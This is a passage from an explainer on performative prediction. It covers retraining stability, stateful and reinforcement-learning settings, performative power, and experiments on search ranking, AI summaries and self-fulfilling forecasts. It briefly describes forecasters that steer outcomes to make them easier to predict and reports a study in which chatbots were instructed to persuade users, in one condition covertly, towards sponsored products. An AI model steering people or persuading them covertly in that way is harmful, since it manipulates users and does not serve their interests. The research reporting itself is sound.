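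Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, whose ideas win approval only because of who is listening. The comparison is fair if the aim is low error. But the stable forecast is more useful to a reader who wants to know the chance of heads, because 0.5 is the only announced probability that turns out to be correct.

### Searching for the optimal model

To find the optimal model, an analyst has to learn how the data would respond to models that nobody has deployed. The analyst can simulate that response if the distribution map is known well enough, but otherwise has to run experiments.

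The most direct method, which Miller and colleagues propose, has two stages. The analyst first deploys a variety of models to estimate the distribution map, then finds the model with the lowest performative risk, treating the estimate as correct. With the original coin, the forecaster could announce 0.6 and observe heads 72 per cent of the time, then announce 0.9 and observe 78 per cent. A straight line through the two results gives a true probability of heads of 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the announced forecast, and so announcing 0.833 gives the lowest error. The calculation fails if the true probability does not change linearly with the forecast.

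Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that ordinary retraining can supply the same information. The first three models in the coin example had θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. θ rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008, so the feedback is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2. The coin's own bias is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The feedback and the bias give the stable point, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, without further retraining, and for this coin they also give the optimum, 0.2/0.6. Hardt warns that the calculation fails if the feedback changes from one round to the next.

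Another approach is to improve the model step by step, using the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as the parameters change. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents a method of this kind called performative gradient descent. Under performativity, the gradient has two parts. One is the change in loss on fixed data, which ordinary training uses, and the other is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data. At the coin's stable point, where θ = 0.25, the first part is zero, so retraining stops there. The second part is −2εθ = −0.1, so raising θ would still reduce the error.

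Izzo and colleagues estimate the second part by assuming a known general form for the data, such as a bell curve whose centre depends on the model. They compare estimates of the centre across recent deployments to see how it moves. This requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is feasible for a short scoring formula but not for a neural network with millions of parameters. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a similar method in which the analyst deploys slightly altered copies of the current model and compares the resulting data.

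Downhill search can also get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Miller and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if ε ≤ γ/(2β) and the distribution map satisfies a further condition. Roughly, the data that results from deploying a model halfway between two others must be no harder for any fixed predictor to predict than an even mixture of the data from those two. For some simple kinds of shift, the guarantee holds however strong the feedback is. In their example, a predicted landslide keeps voters at home and shifts the margin of victory by an amount proportional to the model's parameters.

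*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) drops the assumption that performative risk has a single valley. It measures the harm done by experimenting as regret, the total by which the deployed models' performative risk exceeds the lowest possible. The task resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, except that a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid. An analyst who deploys a model sees the data it produces and can calculate how any other model would have scored on them. If another model scores badly on those data, and deploying it could shift them only slightly, the analyst can rule it out without trying it, because it would also score badly on the data it produced. In the extreme case where predictions have no influence on the data, one deployment that yields enough data is sufficient to find the best model.

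The search for the best model is slow when feedback is stronger. After T deployments, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the chosen model and the best one shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d measures how many dimensions the near-optimal models fill. Halving that limit takes 8 times as many deployments when d = 1 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10, which is too many for any bank's lending model.

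### Retraining under strong feedback

Above the threshold γ/β, where retraining can fail, stable models still exist under mild conditions but can be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They consider a fast algorithm unlikely. Finding a stable model is this hard even when the loss is a simple quadratic, the data shift linearly, and the feedback is only slightly above the threshold. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies on retraining steps needs exponentially many of them.

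In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the forecaster choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. A learning algorithm can find a stable mixture without any assumption about how people react if it has "no regret," meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Some algorithms achieve this even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so the result holds however the public reacts.

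In practice, the change can be as small as retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the central bank example, a newspaper that always prints the average of past outcomes, starting from 0, would print 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. Its forecasts settle close to one half instead of alternating endlessly between 0 and 1. If the newspaper then draws at random from its past forecasts, runs occur about half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. As with the randomised forecasts in Perdomo's work on trial and error, the record is good on average, but each individual forecast is still wrong by about one half. The result also does not guarantee low performative risk, although Farina and Perdomo show that in this example the mixture of forecasts also approaches the optimum.

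Hardt instead assumes that outcomes contain a "stable signal," a part that does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a video for one minute on its merits, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of watch time. Starting from 0, retraining gives predictions of 1, 2.5 and 4.75 minutes, which keep growing without limit. A common technique called regularisation adds a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty counts as much as the squared error, each new prediction is half the watch time that the previous prediction produced. The predictions are then 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16 minutes, and converge to 2.

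At that point, the model predicts 2 minutes, but people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. A video with twice the merit would get a prediction of 4 minutes, so the platform ranks its videos correctly even though its predictions are too low. Correct rankings may be enough for a recommendation system, but not for a doctor who has to tell a patient their risk. Anagnostides and colleagues also caution that heavier regularisation can remove the meaningful stable points of the original problem.

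### Learning from a sample that reacts

Most of this theory treats the distribution map as acting on a whole population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what an organisation can conclude from a sample. For example, a company might test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the app predicted and all other drivers do the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the company's data but fails on release.

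Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in the sample. The limits are looser when a larger share of the sample changes in response to the predictions. A job centre that uses predictions of long-term unemployment to decide whom to train therefore faces a trade-off, because the more people it helps, the less it can learn from its records about how the model would work elsewhere.

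They illustrate the limits with German labour-market records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or about 3 per cent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. They treat these changes as reactions to predictions and calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's average logarithmic loss in the population exceeds its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. The reactions account for 0.29 of this bound and the limited sample size for 0.01. The guarantee is weak, since a forecaster who gave everyone a probability of one half would have a loss of only 0.69. The records also include no predictions that job centres actually used, so the result does not measure real feedback.

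When a model is repeatedly retrained on the same sample of people as they react to it, the first version, trained before anybody has reacted, has the tightest guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying that version and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will react. Retraining can still reduce the error even though the guarantee is looser. In the original coin example, it reduced the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.1875. Their advice suits an organisation that knows little about how people will react and wants protection against the worst case, but one with good reason to expect weak and steady feedback may do better to retrain.

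## What changes when past predictions leave lasting effects?

The one-step theory of retraining assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever models the institution deployed before it. This is a fair assumption for a navigation app, because traffic adjusts to new recommendations within hours. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a new scoring model. A bank that retrains every year is then fitting its model to people who are still reacting to earlier models. Similarly, what people listen to on a music service depends on all the playlists it has recommended to them, not just the latest.

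### A population with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map. If the data currently follow the distribution d and the institution deploys model θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

When past predictions leave lasting effects, the population has a state, its current distribution d, which can depend on every earlier model. The one-step framework is the special case in which d does not affect the next distribution.

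When past predictions have lasting effects, the data can keep changing even if the model stays the same. Brown and colleagues therefore define stability for a distribution d and a model θ together. The pair is stable if deploying θ again doesn't change d, so that Tr(d; θ) = d, and if no other model has a lower average loss on d.

The earlier coin has a 0.7 probability of heads without a forecast and 0.6 + 0.2p after an announcement of p. If the probability moves only halfway towards that value in each round, the forecaster always retrains before the coin has fully reacted to the last forecast. An announcement of 0.7 would eventually bring the probability to 0.74, but it has reached only 0.72 when the forecaster retrains. The new forecast of 0.72 raises the eventual value to 0.744, and the probability moves to 0.732.

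The alternative is to keep each forecast in place for a while and let the coin catch up.

| Round | Forecast, retraining every round | Probability of heads | Forecast, retraining every third round | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.732 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.700 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.744 |
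| 6 | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.735 | 0.746 |

Both methods approach the stable pair, in which the forecast and the coin's probability are both 0.75. A forecaster who retrains every round needs five rounds and five retrainings to get within 0.005 of it, while one who waits needs six rounds but two retrainings.

### When retraining still converges

The convergence condition of Brown and colleagues limits how much the next distribution can shift to ε times any change in the current distribution, plus the same ε times any change in the model. If ε is below 1 and a model stays in place long enough, the population converges to a distribution that depends only on that model. Without this condition, the data might alternate between two distributions forever, even if the model never changes.

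Retraining every round converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β and γ are again the smoothness and curvature of the loss. For squared error β equals γ, so ε must be below 1/2, whereas the one-step theory allows anything below 1.

An example from the paper shows why the limit is stricter. The outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast. With ε = 0.6 and a first forecast of 1, retraining gives forecasts of 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without bound. If the outcome were only 1 + εθ, the forecasts would settle at 2.5. Waiting for the full reaction before retraining would not help. Permanently raising the forecast by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 at first, then by a further 0.36, and eventually by 1.5 in total, so each retraining would still change the forecast by more than the last one did. In the halfway coin, by contrast,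 old influence fades as new influence arrives, and the total effect of a lasting change in the forecast is still only 0.2. That coin converges even though its ε of 0.5 narrowly misses the condition, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

Brown and colleagues prove guarantees in which waiting for people to catch up before retraining takes more elapsed time than retraining every round. They also compared the two methods in a simulation, using three copies of the credit records from the earlier experiment on gaming. Applicants in the first copy responded to the lender's current model, those in the second to the previous model, and those in the third to the one before that. Retraining every round took less elapsed time at every strength of gaming they tried. Waiting for all three groups to catch up took fewer retrainings when gaming was weak or moderate. When gaming was strong,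 accuracy also rose much more slowly for the lender who waited.

Brown and colleagues had expected a lender that waited between retrainings to be fairer to the applicants who heard about new models last. Over the first ten rounds, with moderate gaming by applicants, the group that heard first received predictions 2.37 per cent more favourable than the group that heard last when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more favourable when it waited. The researchers saw no clear advantage for either method.

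A stable pair may not have the lowest error. Since a model's error now changes over time, Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss on the data the population settles into if the model stays in place. The distance between a stable model and the model with the lowest long-run loss is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). This is the one-step bound divided by 1 − ε, so it becomes very loose when the population's memory is long.

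Farina and Perdomo drop the limits on memory and let the data depend in any way on the whole history of models. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. But if the institution had used that fixed model from the start, the data would have been different. The longer the memory, the less this comparison can be used to judge what a different choice would have achieved.

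### Policies that change their own environment

Reinforcement learning trains a system to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. The standard model has fixed rewards for the actions available in each state and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both depend on the policy in use. A self-driving car, for instance, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave, and then has to drive among them.

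A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would yield more reward in the environment it has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would yield more reward in the environment that the other policy would produce. A stable policy may not be optimal, even when there is only one state. In one example, a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a yields a reward of 1/2 − εθ, and b yields 1/2 + εθ. These could be a radio station's choices between an unfamiliar song, a, and a favourite, b, which listeners enjoy more when they hear it less often. Always choosing b is stable because both actions then yield 1/2, so switching would gain nothing. Choosing a a quarter of the time yields the highest possible average reward, 1/2 + ε/8. Retraining would move the system away from this policy because b now yields more than a, but always choosing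 b would remove its extra reward.

To study retraining, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by d(s, a), the number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Total reward is linear in d, so, as with a straight-line loss, a tiny change in rewards can make the best choice of d jump from one extreme to another. They therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², which curves the objective so that the best choice changes gradually. This is regularisation again, and it favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions.

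They prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − g)⁴,

where S is the number of states, g is the discount factor, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how far rewards and transitions respond to the policy. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ would have to exceed about 2 million. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would swamp it. The theorem is useful only when the policy's influence on its environment is extremely small.

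The experiments were less demanding. In a small grid world, one agent steers a figure towards a goal while avoiding squares that carry penalties. Other agents, who see slightly different maps, can overrule its moves if they accept a penalty. The first agent retrains, and the others adjust to its new policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the others responded very abruptly to small differences in the value of their actions. With a smoother response, it settled only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it settle faster. When the first agent improved its policy in steps instead of optimising fully, large steps made it diverge. With limited data, the policy ended up near the stable one, and more recorded journeys brought it closer. The experiments measured whether the policy settled, but not how much less reward it earned than the performatively optimal one.

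### Environments that shift gradually

Users of a real platform are more likely to adapt over several rounds than all at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) therefore models each environment as depending on both the previous environment and the policy. It treats these two influences separately, whereas Brown and colleagues covered both with a single ε. If the environment changes slowly but reacts only weakly to the current policy, waiting between retrainings requires much less regularisation than retraining every round.

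A learner that waits between retrainings uses only the data from the last round before each one and discards the rest. Rank and colleagues propose keeping data from all the rounds in which a policy was in place, with more from the recent ones, because in a slowly changing environment the older data are nearly as informative as the new. They tested this in a version of the grid world in which the second agent blends its new response with its previous behaviour. Their method settled fastest, both when the new response had a weight of 0.5 and when it had a weight of 0.15. Part of the advantage came from having more data at each retraining. They measured the distance to the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so a method could do well by settling quickly on a mediocre policy.

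### From stable to optimal policies

Retraining stops at stable policies because each round treats the current environment as fixed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead has the learner try small variations of its policy in opposite directions, deploying each one and measuring its reward in the environment that results. The learner uses the differences in reward to estimate which changes increase reward once the environment's reaction is included. The learner then moves part of the way in the best direction and repeats the procedure.

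They prove that this comes as close as desired to the performatively optimal policy in a polynomial number of trials, which no earlier method had done. The proof requires that the environment react smoothly, that every policy visit every state often enough, and that the regularisation, a bonus for random behaviour, outweigh the environment's reaction. The optimum is defined with that bonus included. Halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many trials, and each trial means deploying a different policy. That is feasible in a simulator, and in their simulation the method earned more reward than retraining did. On a platform whose users need weeks to adjust, each trial would take weeks.

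Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the environment reacts. For predictions, choosing at random among several models was enough to guarantee stability. For policies, it guarantees only local stability, meaning that no change looks worthwhile when judged by the states the current policies visit. A very different policy would visit other states and might do much better there. The current policies' data provide little information about those states, whereas existing data are enough to score a rival predictive model. Mandal constructs an environment in which some mixture of policies is perfectly stable in the local sense, but for every mixture, some other policy would do substantially better.

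### Forecasting as a sequence of decisions

Brown and colleagues note that performative prediction is formally a special case of reinforcement learning, although retraining exploits past observations and never explores. Kehrenberg and colleagues show how the two correspond for a population with memory. The state is the current data distribution, the action is the choice of model to deploy, the transition map gives the next state, and the reward depends on the model's error. This description also covers a forecaster who only publishes probabilities.

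Suppose the halfway coin has settled at 0.75, with a forecast of 0.75. Retraining doesn't change the forecast, and the average squared error is 0.1875 in every round. A forecaster who knew how the coin reacts could minimize the error in the next round alone by announcing about 0.781, for an error of 0.1867. The forecast with the lowest average error over a long series of rounds is 0.833. Announcing it raises the error to 0.1889 in the first round, because the coin has moved only to 0.758. The error falls to 0.1861 in the second round, which brings the average over the two rounds back to 0.1875, and approaches 0.1833 after that.

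The forecaster who announces 0.833 accepts a worse score now to make the coin more predictable later. This is planning in the ordinary sense, even though the only output is a number. The coin and the form of the answer are the same in all of these cases, and only the error to be minimised differs. Whether a system that outputs only predictions is formally just predicting, or also choosing actions, therefore depends on whether its training objective counts the later effects of its predictions.

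## How strongly do real predictions move their outcomes?

The coin's response strength of 0.2 in the earlier examples is an assumption. Whether a real forecaster can gain anything by steering outcomes depends on how strongly real people respond to forecasts, which researchers can only learn by measurement.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of a firm's influence over the people who use its service. Performative power is the largest average change in users that the firm could cause by switching to another of the predictors available to it:

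P = max over f in F of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sum runs over the n users. For each user u, z(u) is what the user does now and z_f(u) is what the user would do under predictor f. F is the set of predictors the firm could deploy, and dist is a measure of difference chosen to suit the investigation.

Suppose a video platform has three viewers and could replace its current predictor with either of two others. The table gives the minutes each viewer spends on football videos.

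| | Viewer A | Viewer B | Viewer C | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current predictor | 10 | 20 | 60 | |
| Predictor 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Predictor 2 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 20 |

The platform's performative power over football viewing is 20 minutes. Total viewing under predictor 2 is still 90 minutes, so looking only at the total would miss the change. If the platform could use predictor 1 for viewer A and predictor 2 for the others, the average change would rise to (20 + 15 + 30)/3, or about 21.7 minutes. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in a model where people adapt to a decision rule, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

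Performative power is meant for competition regulators, who usually judge market power by prices or market shares. The Lerner index, for example, compares a firm's price with the cost of producing one more unit. Prices and market shares work poorly for a video site where viewers pay nothing and many account holders never log in. To estimate performative power, a regulator needs to know how users respond to a change, but does not have to decide which firms belong to the market. The estimate reflects even competitors the regulator overlooks, because the option of switching to them affects how users respond.

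Competition lowers performative power in this model. If applicants can raise their credit scores at some cost to meet a lender's threshold, they will spend no more than the loan is worth to them over their best alternative. This limits how much any lender can change their behavior. When two identical lenders compete for applicants who choose the lower threshold, each undercuts the other until a lower threshold would mean lending at a loss. If one then raises its threshold, applicants go to the other and adapt as they did before. Neither lender can change what applicants do, so each has a performative power of zero. This result depends on applicants being able to switch freely, and lenders who colluded would have a monopolist's power.

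The measure also separates two ways of reducing error. Write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on the data that an earlier model φ produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

A firm reduces the first term by learning about people as they are, and the second by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, the original coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the earlier forecast was 0.5. On those tosses, a forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.228 for a forecast of 0.833. But announcing a forecast changes the coin's bias, which lowers the error by 0.016 for 0.7 and by 0.044 for 0.833. The forecast of 0.833 therefore ends up with the lower error, 0.184 compared with 0.194, even though it fits the old tosses less well.

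Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is again the loss's sensitivity to the data. A firm with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering. Performative power isn't necessarily harmful, since a firm could use it to get people to see a doctor.

### Rearranging search results

Performative power is the largest effect a firm could have through any one change it could make, so the measured effect of one such change is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues took their first estimate from an older study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first produced 0.0048 extra clicks per showing. That increased the second slot's usual click rate by 21 per cent, but it amounted to only about one extra click for every 208 showings.

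Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on Google search. In 2017 the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the case depended partly on how far the order of results redirects traffic. The researchers could not alter Google's ranking, so they wrote a browser extension that altered what participants saw. After each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements swapped two results, and others removed the advertisements or shopping boxes. A control group of searches kept Google's own order.

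Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. On Google, the top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when it swapped places with the second. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. On searches that brought up shopping boxes, about 3 per cent of the total, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes cut the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

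Whichever result was shown first drew the most clicks on average. Click data would therefore seem to confirm any of these orders, which makes each one close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice drew more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when moved there.

The researchers recruited participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for other users. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimate what such figures could mean for a rival price-comparison site. If 80 per cent of the site's referrals come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, Google could redirect roughly 30 per cent of the site's traffic by making small changes to the page.

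### AI summaries and shopping assistants

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, applied the same technique to an AI feature, using a browser extension to remove the AI-written summaries that Google displays with its search results. They randomly assigned 1,065 American users to ordinary search, search without summaries or a fully conversational version. About 42 per cent of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, users clicked on an average of 0.61 unsponsored links when the extension removed the summary and 0.38 when they saw it, so the summaries reduced these clicks by 38 per cent. Users did not search more often to compensate, and they were equally satisfied with or without the summaries.

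Clicks take little effort, and choices that matter more to people may be harder to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive. The experimenters secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so 20 per cent of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants choosing one |
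|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% |
| First place in a chatbot's list | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

High placement in search results had no detectable effect here, perhaps because people compare books they intend to keep more carefully than links they can close. Persuasion by chatbot worked far better, and only 22 per cent of the participants who faced the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Because the chatbots were instructed to persuade, the experiment measures what a company could achieve with an assistant (its performative power), not what assistants do by default.

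Attitudes appear to move less than clicks or purchases. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing them more or fewer posts hostile to democracy or to the other party changed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

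### Expectations and forecasts

In all of these experiments, a company's system decides what people see. A forecast that someone only reads or hears can affect the outcome only by changing that person's beliefs. In the classic test of this, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave an intelligence test to the pupils of a Californian elementary school. They told teachers that the test could identify children about to make unusual progress, and named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. By the end of the school year, the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Most of the difference came from the two youngest grades, where few children were named and critics found some of the test scores implausible.

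Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of such research in 2005. They concluded that teachers' expectations do fulfil themselves, but that the effect is usually small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of achievement for a one-standard-deviation difference in expectations. The effects tend to fade over time instead of accumulating, and may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. Expectations probably predict achievement mostly because teachers judge their pupils correctly, so a correlation between expectations and results doesn't show how much the expectations changed the results. An earlier analysis of 18 experiments by Stephen Raudenbush found that giving teachers false information about pupils had almost no effect on the pupils' IQ when the teachers had already known them for more than two weeks.

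Election forecasts reach people who have less first-hand knowledge to set against them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) compared two ways of presenting the same forecast. If a candidate is expected to win 55 per cent of the vote, with a typical error of four points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 89 per cent. In a survey experiment, people were more confident of the result when they saw the chance of winning than when they saw the vote share. In a second experiment, a game in which voting cost money, lopsided chances of winning made people less willing to vote, but forecasts of vote share had no clear effect. If the leader's supporters are the ones who stay at home, the forecast is self-defeating. The evidence from real elections is weaker. In survey data from 2016, people who expected a decisive result reported voting less, but they may have differed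 from other people in other ways.

People can also react to a prediction without knowing what it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants one box containing $1 and another containing either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only the second. An AI system had supposedly predicted their choice and put $3 in the second box only if it predicted they would take only that box. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. But 41 per cent of participants gave up the dollar, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had determined the contents. In a larger replication, the figures were about 43 and 15 per cent.

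In another of their experiments, the supposed predictor made the same prediction for each participant in all five rounds, and its average accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise was significant only for participants whom the system always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so they earned nothing if they chose it alone, and they may have learned to take both boxes to get the dollar.

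### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk, and the department wanted schools to make the high-risk predictions self-defeating by helping those pupils graduate on time.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined four cohorts totalling about 215,000 pupils. The labels predicted graduation well, with nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduating on time and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. To test whether the labels also affected graduation, the researchers used regression discontinuity, comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils are almost identical apart from the label,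 so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is evidence that the label had an effect.

Labelling pupils high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labelling them moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, but they also allow for a considerable benefit, since five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison would also miss any benefit shared by pupils on both sides of a cut-off, such as a school paying more attention to dropout in general. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were not much more encouraging. In one trial with 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly within a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

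According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools what to do about a pupil's score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Perdomo and colleagues doubt that identifying pupils was the main difficulty. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and the researchers argue that directing help by school and district would have worked as well as using individual scores.

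### What makes a prediction influential

A prediction's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it influences the outcome. Wisconsin's scores ranked pupils well but may have changed nothing, whereas Naito and Shirado changed people's choices with a predictor that did not exist. The number of steps between the prediction and the outcome seems to matter more. A search engine reorders the page using its own prediction of relevance, and the user then only has to click. A dropout score has no effect until a counsellor reads it, finds the money for tutoring and chooses tutoring that works.

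Influence also depends on what else people know. Teachers who already knew their pupils ignored false predictions about them. The order of search results mattered more for queries with many possible answers, though Mendler-Dünner and colleagues caution that this pattern may not be causal. The book experiment suggests that position alone steers people less when they care about the choice, but that an assistant can overcome this by arguing for an option. A prediction should therefore have the most influence where people cannot easily check it and someone with the power to bring about the outcome acts on it directly, as a doctor can after a bleak prognosis or a crowd of investors can after a forecast of falling prices.

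## What happens in an economy where people act on forecasts?

In most of the cases so far, one forecaster publishes a number and other people react to it. In a market, nearly everybody forecasts, and the forecasts together determine the price. A farmer deciding in spring how much wheat to sow has to guess the autumn price, which depends on how much other farmers sow based on their own guesses.

### Rational expectations

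Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, built a theory on this circularity. Take a crop that nobody can store. If farmers expect a high price they plant more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. A simple market of this kind is

p = (20/21)(123 − pᵉ) + noise,

where pᵉ is the price that farmers expect on average, and the noise covers the weather and other surprises that average out to zero. If farmers expect 70, the price averages about 50.5. If they expect 50, it averages about 69.5. Only an expectation of 60 produces an average price of 60, because (20/21) × 63 = 60. Muth called expectations "rational" if they agree with the theory's own prediction in this way. The requirement is a fixed point, like f(p) = p, except that the forecast is in the minds of the producers and not in a newspaper.

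Muth argued that competition would push expectations towards this point. If farmers kept expecting the wrong price, anybody who understood the market could profit, for instance by going into farming or selling the farmers better forecasts. He did not claim that farmers solve equations, agree with one another or predict perfectly. He concluded that a public forecast of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani had studied should have no substantial effect, because people already expect the predicted outcome. The exception is a forecast based on inside information.

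The theory holds despite individual mistakes as long as they cancel out. Muth acknowledged that it would need modifying if the mistakes were strongly correlated. Suppose every farmer expects last year's price. After a year at 70, the price averages 50.5, then 69.1, then 51.4, and it takes nearly fifty harvests to come within 1 of the fixed point. All the farmers are wrong in the same direction each year, so averaging their forecasts does not remove the error.

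### Several forecasts that would come true

The wheat market has only one rational expectation, but a bank can have more than one. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed this with a model of why sound banks suffer runs, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version. A hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank puts the money into projects that pay $2 per dollar at the end but only $1 if the bank liquidates them early. Twenty-five of them will turn out to need their money early. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left at the end among those who wait.

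If only those 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates $32 of its projects. The other $68 grow to $136, which gives the 75 patient depositors $1.81 each. Waiting earns them more than withdrawing only if enough of the others wait too.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

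A patient depositor who expects 57 or more withdrawals should therefore withdraw as well. If everybody believes a forecast of 56 or fewer, 25 people withdraw, and if everybody believes a forecast of 57 or more, all 100 do. Only forecasts of 25 and 100 therefore come true. A forecast of 99 fails because the hundredth depositor would believe it and withdraw too. The reaction function jumps upwards here, which leaves a correct forecast on each side of the jump. In the earlier case of a central bank that rescues a troubled bank only above a threshold, the function jumped downwards and no forecast could be right.

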